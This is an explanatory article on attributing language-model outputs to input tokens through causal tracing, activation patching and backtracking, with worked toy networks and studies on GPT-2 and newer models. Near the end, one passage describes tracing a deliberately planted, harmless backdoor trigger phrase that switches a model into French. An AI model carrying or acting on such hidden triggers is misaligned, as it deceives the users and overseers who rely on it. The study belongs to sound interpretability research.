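# Causal tracing and backtracking through layered neural networks: attributing an output to input tokens

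## Background: what it means to attribute an output to input tokens

Input attribution gives each part of a model's input an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed to a given output. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. People use these scores to find out why a model made up a fact, which phrase in a prompt triggered a harmful answer, or whether a translation system chose a pronoun by stereotype. The two most important families of methods for layered networks are causal tracing, which replaces values inside the network and measures how the output changes, and backtracking, which starts at the output and follows or divides credit backward toward the input.

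Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a decent language model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, does this. They named the task of completing the sentence with the name that appeared only once indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time and an average probability of 49%. The task is still used as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), where GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right.

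Several input tokens could be called responsible for the output "Mary". The earlier "Mary" matters because the output is a copy of it. The second "John" matters because it rules out John as the recipient. If it were changed to "Mary", the right completion would be "John", even though the first "Mary" would be unchanged. The words "gave" and "to" matter because without them the sentence wouldn't call for a recipient. Any ranking of these tokens depends on what "responsible" means and on how the model turns tokens into a prediction.

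### From tokens to logits

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. These vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (a small two-step network, also called a feedforward block). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses $x_i^0$ for the embedding at position $i$ and $x_i^l$ for the vector at that position after layer $l$. The vectors and other values that the network computes while processing an input are called its activations.

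A layer adds to its input and does not overwrite it:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds to it stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it.

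Attention is the only step at which information moves between positions. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the block's output is the sum of theirs. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At position $i$ the head's output is

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

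Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ sets the weight $a_{ij}$, which is how much the head takes from position $j$. The head takes the value $x_jW_V$, and $W_O$ maps it back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from can be separated from what information it moves.

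The Mary and John prompt shows why this separation matters for attribution. Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the last layers, which they called Name Mover Heads, that copy the correct name to the output and give it an average attention weight of 0.59. Other heads detect that "John" has occurred twice and change the Name Mover Heads' queries so that they attend less to "John". "Mary" therefore affects the output through the values and the second "John" affects it through the queries, but a single score per token puts both effects on the same scale.

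The MLP block works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The nonlinear function $g$ acts on each entry separately. The simplest common choice is $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of $g(xW_{\text{in}})$ is a neuron. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, suggest thinking of the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ as pattern detectors. The better the input matches a neuron's column, the more of that neuron's output vector the block adds to the stream.

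Before each block, modern transformers also normalize the vector. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu(z)$ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, then applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Llama 2 and many other models use RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square. Either way, the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large addition by one head rescales everything else the next block receives.

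At the end the model multiplies the final vector at the last position $n$ by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit of a word $w$ splits into one term per component, apart from the final normalization:

$$\text{logit}(w) = \Big(x_n^0 + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\, W_U[:,w]$$

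These terms belong to components, so they don't by themselves attribute the output to input tokens. The vectors that a late head reads already mix information from many positions. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the stream's space at one position often holds information about other tokens. Attributing an output to an activation at the position of the word "store" is therefore not the same as attributing it to the word itself.

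Attribution also requires choosing how to measure the output. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. Researchers often use the difference between two logits, here "Mary" minus "John", which averaged 3.56 in the GPT-2 small experiments. The difference cancels whatever raises both names equally, such as grammar that calls for a person. The choice of comparison word can change which tokens look responsible. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Asking why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" is different from asking why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking". Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score has no fixed meaning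 until someone states which model score it explains, for which output, what stays fixed, how the model generated the text and which tokens may receive credit.

### Sensitivity, contribution and causal effect

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a token attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, a generated output and a set of sources in the input, and returns one number per source "signifying its influence". This definition doesn't specify what influence means, and people commonly interpret the same number in at least three ways.

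Sensitivity is the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. An embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, each with its own gradient, so the length of the whole gradient vector is commonly used as the token's score. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use this score for the logit of a target word and show that it measures the most the logit could change if the token's embedding moved a small fixed distance. A single backward pass through the network gives the score for every token. However, such a small move doesn't correspond to any edit of the text. Even the nearest alternative to "Mary" is another word some distance away, and the gradient at "Mary" may be a poor guide to the effect of substituting that word.

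An input's contribution is its share of the network's output, as assigned by a rule that splits the output among the inputs. The shares usually add up to the output or to its difference from some reference output. The split is obvious when the output is a plain sum, but when inputs multiply each other or pass through a ReLU together, someone has to choose a rule, and different rules give different shares.

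*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, gives a toy function that shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Let $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$, with both inputs at 0, so $Y = 0 + 1 = 1$. The gradient is 1 with respect to $X_1$ and 0 with respect to $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. But the whole value of 1 comes from the cosine term, so the contribution is entirely from $X_2$. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

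Causal effect is the change in the output when someone sets one part to a stated other value $x_i'$, leaves the other inputs alone and runs the model again:

$$\text{effect}_i = f(x) - f(x \mid do(x_i = x_i'))$$

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation and marks a value the experimenter has set. In the toy function, setting $X_2$ to $\pi$ drops the output from 1 to −1, an effect of 2. Setting $X_2$ to 0 has no effect, because it was already 0. So $X_2$ has zero sensitivity, a contribution of 1, and a causal effect that depends on the replacement value.

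The boundaries are a bit less sharp than this suggests. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) points out that a gradient can be viewed as the causal effect of a very small step. In practice, the problem is that people compute sensitivity or contribution and then talk as if they had replaced the token. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on attribution, recommends a direct check. If the scores pick out "France" in a prompt about its capital, the check is to change "France" to "Italy" and see whether the answer becomes "Rome".

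Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. The warning applies most strongly to claims about the world, such as whether a patient's blood pressure causes a disease. Causal claims about the model alone are easier to test than those in most sciences, because anyone with access to the network can change one token, hold the others fixed and read off the new logits. The difficulty is in choosing what to replace the token with and interpreting the results when tokens interact.

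Even with two inputs, interaction can make their separate effects add up to more than the output. For example, $f = x_1x_2$ has an output of 1 at $(1,1)$. Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each input has an effect of 1 and the two effects add up to 2. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, in general, one number per input gives too few degrees of freedom to describe a nonlinear interaction.

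### Why a causal effect needs a baseline

Attributing an output to an input token means comparing the token's effect with the effect of having something else in its place. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They therefore define attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents absence. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

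The choice of baseline can completely change how much credit each input gets, even when the model and the prediction stay the same. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, $f = x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the two inputs get equal credit. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, $x_1$ doesn't change, so the whole difference in output is due to $x_2$.

A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no equivalent. Candidates include a vector of zeros, a padding token, an average embedding and unrelated text. *DeltaTrace* (2026) instead replaces all the tokens under study with end-of-sequence tokens and divides the resulting difference in score among the replaced tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary left-to-right models have no trained representation of a missing token, so they never learned to treat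 zeros or padding as an absence of information. The model in that paper learned by filling in masked tokens, so its mask token can reasonably be taken to mean "nothing known at this position".

In the Mary and John prompt, the sensible replacements are other names, but different names give different effects. Changing the second "John" to "Tom" leaves the prompt favoring neither earlier name, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should fall to around zero. Changing it to "Mary" should make the difference negative, which is a larger effect from the same token. Replacing one name with another can show that the name's identity mattered, but it can't show the effect of having a name there, because every version of the prompt has one in that position. Wang and colleagues used a method with a similar limit inside the network. They replaced activations with averages over sentences containing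 three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name it was but keeps the information that it was a name. They had found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results.

An attribution score computed for one kind of replacement can also mislead about another. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this on a vision model whose connections follow a map of real neural wiring, comparing attribution scores with the measured effect of changing each connection. The scores ranked the important connections highly with every baseline tested, but their sizes were meaningful only for the kind of replacement used to compute them.

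### A small network with two sufficient inputs

A network small enough to work out by hand makes these distinctions easier to check:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The input is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | $y$ |
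|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The design adapts one that Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate saturation, where an output has stopped responding to its inputs. Going from the baseline to the input raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so there is one unit of output to attribute. Either input alone is enough for $y = 1$, and the formula treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically. A language model is in a similar situation when its prompt states the same fact twice and one statement would have been enough for the answer.

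## What the methods assume about layers

Causal tracing and backtracking both treat a network as a chain of equations, each of which computes some activations from earlier ones. For the small network with two sufficient inputs, the equations are

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

A set of equations like this is a structural causal model (SCM) if each equation describes a mechanism that sets the variable on its left. *Neural Network Attributions* shows that a feedforward network of any depth is an SCM, with neurons as the variables and arrows running from each layer to the next. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds that nothing inside the network is random, so the input and the intervention together determine all the activations and the output.

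A hard intervention, as defined in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In the small network at input $(1,1)$, setting $h_2$ to 0 leaves $h_1$ at 2, so $y$ rises from 1 to 2. No input can produce this state, because $h_1 = 2$ requires the inputs to sum to 2, which makes $h_2$ equal 1. Activation patching is a hard intervention whose constant is an activation copied from another run, and it too can put the network into states that no input produces.

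A network's weights already give its causal equations, whereas economists and doctors usually have to discover theirs. Geiger and colleagues point out that in this sense we know all the low-level causal facts about a network before we start. But billions of exact equations don't explain anything to a person, so attribution has to summarize them.

### The average causal effect of an input

If the question is only about inputs, the model can omit the hidden layers. *Neural Network Attributions* starts at the output, replaces each neuron with its formula in terms of the layer below, and repeats until only inputs remain. In the small network, this recovers the single formula for $y$ in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The substitution is valid because intervening on an input leaves all the hidden equations unchanged. However, the reduced model has no $h_2$ to intervene on, and two networks that compute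 the same function in different ways have the same reduced model.

The paper then defines the average causal effect (ACE) of setting input $x_i$ to the value $\alpha$:

$$\text{ACE}^{y}_{do(x_i=\alpha)} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i=\alpha)] - \text{baseline}_{x_i}$$

The expectation averages over the other inputs. The baseline is the average of this expectation over the range of $x_i$, with all values treated as equally likely unless the user has better information about their distribution. The ACE therefore measures whether the value $\alpha$ raises or lowers the output relative to the baseline.

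Suppose that in the small network $x_2$ is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1. If $x_1$ is set to $\alpha$, the output is $\alpha$ when $x_2 = 0$ and 1 when $x_2 = 1$, so the expectation is $(\alpha+1)/2$ and the baseline is 3/4. The ACE of $x_1 = 1$ is therefore 1/4. Yet at the input $(1,1)$, changing $x_1$ to 0 does not change the output. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt requires the effect on that input, which can differ from the average over the data.

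Averaging over the other inputs also requires an assumption about whether they change when the experimenter sets $x_i$. The paper assumes that inputs don't cause one another, although they may share a cause. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are alike because the same object produced both, but painting over one pixel doesn't change the next. Under this assumption, the other inputs keep their ordinary distribution, so the method can take their means and covariances from the training data.

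As inputs to the model, tokens in a fixed prompt satisfy the assumption. Changing "Mary" to "Tom" in "Mary lost her keys" leaves "her" in place. A human writer would have changed "her" too, so the intervention can easily create text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data.

### Direct and indirect effects

Sometimes people want to count the effect of one input on another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education and job role, which affect income. A fair predictor might allow status to affect its prediction through education but not directly.

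They split the effect as follows. Let $Z$ be the inputs that $x_i$ causes, $Z_{x_i}$ their values when $x_i$ has its actual value, and $Z_{x_i^*}$ their values when $x_i$ has its baseline value $x_i^*$:

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i, Z_{x_i^*})] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i^*, Z_{x_i^*})]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i^*, Z_{x_i})] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i^*, Z_{x_i^*})]$$

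An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so every indirect effect in it is zero, even if the inputs influence one another in the world. Reddy and colleagues add trainable connections between inputs, following a causal graph that the user supplies. They tested this on synthetic data in which one variable influenced the outcome only through two others. The added connections reduced the error in that variable's estimated total effect from 0.08 to 0.04 and, as one would hope, made no difference for a variable with only a direct effect. This result depends on having the right graph. For a dataset on car fuel economy they had no true graph, so they drew one from domain knowledge and asked GPT-3.5 to check the arrows.

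The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is only true if the two routes don't interact. For example, let $y = xz$, where $z$ copies $x$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 has direct and indirect effects of 0 each, but a total effect of 1.

The same split applies inside a network. If $Z$ is an attention head, the indirect effect of changing the prompt is the part that passes through that head, and the direct effect is the part that reaches the output by other paths.

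### Whole layers and single components

In a plain stack, each layer computes its activations only from the layer below, so all the activations at one layer together determine the output. If an experimenter copies every activation at layer 5 from the clean run into the corrupted run, the corrupted run produces exactly the clean output. This also holds for a standard transformer, provided the copy includes the residual stream at every token position.

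This makes whole-layer patches useless for locating anything, since they succeed at every layer. To learn something, researchers have to patch less: one position, one head, one neuron. But then the rest of the network still carries information from the other run. Consider a component $h = x$ with a skip connection around it, followed by a nonlinear step:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + h - 1)$$

A clean input of 1 gives an output of 1, and a corrupted input of 0 gives 0. Patching the clean $h = 1$ into the corrupted run gives $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$. The patch restores nothing, even though $h$ holds a copy of the input, because the skip connection still carries the corrupted 0. Patching the whole sum $x + h$ restores the output completely.

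In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that the residual stream provides a route around every component of a transformer. An attention head can also be bypassed through the other heads in its layer. In causal inference, a variable that feeds both the path under study and a route around it is called a "recanting witness", and ordinary interventions can't isolate the path when there is one. On some tasks, the resulting error is large enough to change the ranking of the heads.

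### A fixed order without cycles

Tracing requires each activation to depend only on earlier ones. Geiger and colleagues note that a causal model without cycles has exactly one solution. A model with cycles may have no solution, as with $a = b + 1$ and $b = a$, or infinitely many, as with $a = b$ and $b = a$.

Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state forward, so drawing them as a single set of neurons produces a cycle. The usual fix is to unroll them, giving each neuron a separate copy for every time step. *Neural Network Attributions* finds that unrolling is enough when the outputs don't return as inputs. If they do, an intervention at one step changes the later inputs, which violates the assumption that inputs don't cause one another. The method then has to set the chosen value, run the network onward over every training sequence, and recompute the means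 and covariances from the results.

In one of the paper's experiments, the class of each sequence depended on its first three numbers. A small recurrent network learned the task with 98.94% accuracy, but the causal method gave the third number a score of zero. The researchers then replaced each of the three numbers in turn with noise in a million sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. The zero score was therefore correct for the network, which had learned to ignore the third number even though the class depended on it. A gradient-based method gave the third number a positive score.

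Looped language models raise the same issue again because they run the same layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) unrolls them by counting each execution of a layer as a "virtual layer". The models in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) have seven blocks before the loop, four inside it and five after it, so they have 28 virtual layers after four passes through the loop and 140 after 32.

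The unrolled network has no cycles, but "layer 9" could mean either a set of weights or one execution of those weights. Overwriting an activation directly affects one execution, while editing the weights affects all of them. This may partly explain why *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that swapping a single layer hurt a fully looped model considerably more than comparison models on two tasks. Giving the model separate first and last layers outside the loop restored its robustness.

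### An additive residual stream

Splitting a logit into one term per component works because later layers add to the residual stream and leave earlier additions in place. Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, replace the single stream with several parallel ones. With $n$ streams stacked as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^{\top} F_l(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l)$$

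The read weights $H^{\text{pre}}$ combine the streams into one input for the block $F_l$, the write weights $H^{\text{post}}$ distribute its output among the streams, and the mixing matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ blends the streams with each other. In the manifold-constrained version (mHC), the mixing matrix has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns sums to 1, which stops signals from growing out of control.

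Every later mixing matrix therefore multiplies an addition made at layer 5 before it reaches the output. If those matrices were constants, the logit would still split into a sum. But *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model computes all three sets of weights from the streams. Changing a token can therefore change both what a block writes and where everything written earlier goes.

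This matters for models in use. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams, and they mention variants of the design in recent Tencent and Alibaba models. They changed its mixing matrices and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text:

| Change to the mixing matrices | Rise in perplexity |
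|---|---|
| Layers 22–42: no mixing | 1.9% |
| Layers 0–21: no mixing | 41% |
| Layers 0–21: each matrix fixed at its average over sample text | 0.2% |

So the early mixing matters a lot, but it hardly needs to vary from token to token. This helps tracing, because a fixed mixing matrix keeps the stream's sum intact. The read and write weights are harder to simplify. A typical block effectively uses about two streams, yet when Zhao and colleagues kept only the two largest write weights for each token, the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 95.75% to 58.15%. These tests measure the model's overall quality, and a change that barely affects average perplexity could still alter which token a particular answer is attributed to.

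In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters and intervened on individual streams. In their patching experiment, they changed one word in a prompt, copied one stream's activation at one layer between runs, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They couldn't use correct answers as the measure because the model answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly. Streams 0 and 2 had larger effects than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 kept a strong effect into the middle layers.

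Next they set two streams to zero at a layer and restored one. With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%, so each can largely replace the other. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%, although the two held similar representations. Peng and colleagues kept the mixing matrices frozen at their original values during this test, so the percentages exclude any rerouting the damage would otherwise have caused.

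For causal tracing, a layer and a position therefore no longer identify a single vector. A patch must also specify a stream, and the other three give information more ways to bypass the patch. How much they carry seems to depend on the model. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that one stream dominated in much smaller models, so treating them as single-stream models might be roughly accurate. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the dominant stream changes with depth. Agarwal and colleagues trained different streams for different search objectives, and those streams diverged in the final layers.

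### Layers that can be handled one at a time

Most backtracking methods pass credit from one layer to the layer below and then repeat. This works if the layer below supplies everything that the current layer reads. Residual networks strain the assumption even with one stream. Two blocks $g_1$ and $g_2$ with skip connections compute

$$y = x + g_1(x) + g_2\big(x + g_1(x)\big)$$

The second block receives both the original $x$ and the output of the first block. Each block doubles the number of routes from input to output, because a signal can go through it or around it. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, so even at a single position there are $2^{24}$ routes, or about 17 million.

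Treating the whole residual stream as the "layer" separates the steps again, with the skip connection as one more path that carries credit. But the method must still divide the effect of $g_2$ between $x$ and $g_1(x)$, and if $g_2$ is nonlinear, like the $\text{ReLU}(x + h - 1)$ above, someone has to choose a rule for dividing it. Normalization makes this division harder.

### A single pass

Activation patching also needs the activations in the clean and corrupted runs to correspond one to one. They do when the prompts have equal length and the model makes one pass through a fixed stack of layers. But a looped model whose number of passes depends on the prompt might use six on one prompt and nine on the other, leaving the last three without a counterpart. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a model with a component for choosing the number of passes,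 but sets the number manually in all its experiments. This makes the runs comparable, although it ignores any effect the prompt has by changing when the model stops.

In that model, attention doesn't reach back into earlier passes, so the state carried from one pass to the next is the only connection between them. The full carried state therefore works like a complete layer of a plain stack. Some looped designs also feed the original input into every pass, which lets the input bypass the carried state.

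Models that carry a recurrent memory across a text, such as those with linear attention, cause a similar difficulty. An early token's influence may survive only in a state that many later tokens have updated, so patching the state at one moment mixes the effects of all the tokens processed so far. Ordinary text generation also takes multiple passes, because the model processes each token it generates before producing the next.

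## Causal tracing by replacing activations

Causal tracing is the best-known form of activation patching, although researchers use the names loosely. Some use "causal tracing" for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted run, while others use it only for the original version, which corrupts the input with random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against the term for this reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

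### Three runs

The procedure needs a clean prompt $x$, a corrupted prompt $x^*$ of the same length, and a measure $Y$ of the output, such as the probability of the right answer or a logit difference.

1. Clean run: run the model on $x$ and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on $x^*$ and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the model on $x^*$ again, but overwrite one activation $M$ with its stored clean value $M(x)$. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

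Researchers do a separate patched run for each activation they want to test. In a 48-layer model with a ten-token prompt, testing one vector per layer and position takes 480 runs.

The total effect is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The denoising effect is how much of that gap one clean activation closes:

$$\text{total} = Y(x) - Y(x^*), \qquad \text{denoising}(M) = Y\big(x^* \mid M \leftarrow M(x)\big) - Y(x^*)$$

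The patch can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one, which gives the noising effect:

$$\text{noising}(M) = Y(x) - Y\big(x \mid M \leftarrow M(x^*)\big)$$

Heimersheim and Nanda stress the difference between denoising, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, and noising, which tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

In the small network with two sufficient inputs, noising and denoising $x_1$ give different effects. Let the clean input be $(1,1)$ and the corrupted input $(0,0)$, so the total effect is 1. Corrupting $x_1$ in the clean run gives $(0,1)$, where the output is still 1, so the noising effect is 0. Restoring $x_1$ in the corrupted run gives $(1,0)$, where the output is also 1, so the denoising effect is 1.

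| Patched part | Denoising effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | −1 |

The output is $h_1 - h_2$, so each hidden neuron has the same effect in both directions, and these effects add up to the total. The inputs' effects add up to 2 in one direction and 0 in the other. In general, noising and denoising give different results when an activation's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

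Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern as an OR gate. For example, if a prompt states a fact twice, corrupting either mention alone may not change the output, and someone who ran only the noising test could wrongly conclude that neither mention mattered. This is a practical risk, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for measuring how important components are. An AND gate such as $f = x_1x_2$ reverses the pattern, so noising either input lowers the output by 1 and denoising either input recovers nothing.

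### The 2022 experiment on factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the noise-based version to find out where a language model recalls facts. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They selected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, giving the right next token an average probability of 27.0%.

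For the corrupted run, they left the text unchanged and added Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in the subject, here "The Space Needle". In the final version of the paper, the noise is set at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. They repeated each run with ten noise samples. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer to 8.47%, an average total effect of about 18.6 percentage points.

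They then restored one vector at a time, at every layer and position, and averaged the denoising effects over the prompts. The effects were largest in two regions. The "late site" was at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from there. The "early site" was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the vector there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half the total effect. When they chose the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring one vector at the last subject token raised the average probability to 19.5%.

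Meng and colleagues also patched the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention blocks only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested whether the early site depends on the MLP blocks above it. The test restored a clean vector at the subject token as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention blocks did not produce this pattern. The paper concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies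 the result to the end of the prompt. The test does not show whether the early site is a good place to edit a fact.

Adding noise to the token after the subject as well did not move the early site from the last subject token. This suggests that the last subject token did not stand out only because it was the last corrupted token.

Experiments on other models have also found the early and late sites, but MLPs were not always as important. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites, with MLPs dominating the early one, in all four models tested. The early peak was weaker in the models that generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than by writing from left to right. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the experiment on 17 models. The largest effects came from early MLP layers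 in GPT and Llama models, but from early attention layers in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models distilled into Qwen.

The Qwen result is less certain because freezing the early attention layers barely reduced the effect, which contradicts the restoration result. Choe and colleagues think that freezing failed to suppress the attention blocks. A stronger test, which set block outputs to zero over five consecutive layers, matched the restoration result. But the conflict between freezing and restoration could also mean that other components carry the same information.

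### From a map to the input tokens

A causal trace produces a map with one cell for each layer and position. A token's row in the map isn't its attribution score, because the vectors at one position can hold information about other tokens. In the Space Needle prompt, the early site is at "le", the end of "Needle", but the vector there holds information about the whole name.

Researchers can study one input token by corrupting only that token. For example, the corrupted version of the Mary and John prompt might change only the second "John" to "Mary". The difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, before any patching, is the causal effect of that replacement. Researchers can then use patching to trace the effect through the layers.

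At the embedding layer, only restoring the vector at the changed position has an effect, and it recovers the original output completely. Restoring positions before the changed one has no effect at any layer, because attention only moves information to later positions. Once attention heads have copied the relevant information to later positions, restoring the changed position recovers less and restoring those later positions recovers more. After the last layer, only restoring the final position has an effect. A large effect in a cell therefore means that information distinguishing the second "John" from "Mary" has reached that position by that layer, in a form that later layers use.

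Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the effect of a group of tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The corrupted run replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise. Restoring the original activations at all the trigger positions recovered about 100% of the French signal from layer 0, so those tokens were responsible for the switch. Restoring only the last position recovered little at first, then steadily more between layers 3 and 7, where attention heads gather the phrase into one vector. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.

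Corrupting several tokens together can hide what each one does. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If both words are corrupted, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. If only "Nobel" is corrupted, restoring the head's output does bring it back. If only "Peace" is corrupted, restoring the head's output has no effect, but restoring the embedding of "Peace" brings back "Prize". Corrupting the words separately therefore shows which component depends on which word. *PRISM Edit* (2026) applies the same idea to facts that change over time, adding noise to selected groups of tokens to separate the effect of the subject from that of the time expression.

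Even when the whole subject is corrupted, tracing a single prompt can sometimes show which word in the subject the answer depends on. In a prompt about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, Meng and colleagues found that restoring the vectors at "Mitsubishi" recovered the answer, while restoring those at "Electric" didn't. In a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame". The model seems to have guessed from the French title rather than recalled anything about her, which the average over 1,000 prompts would not have shown.

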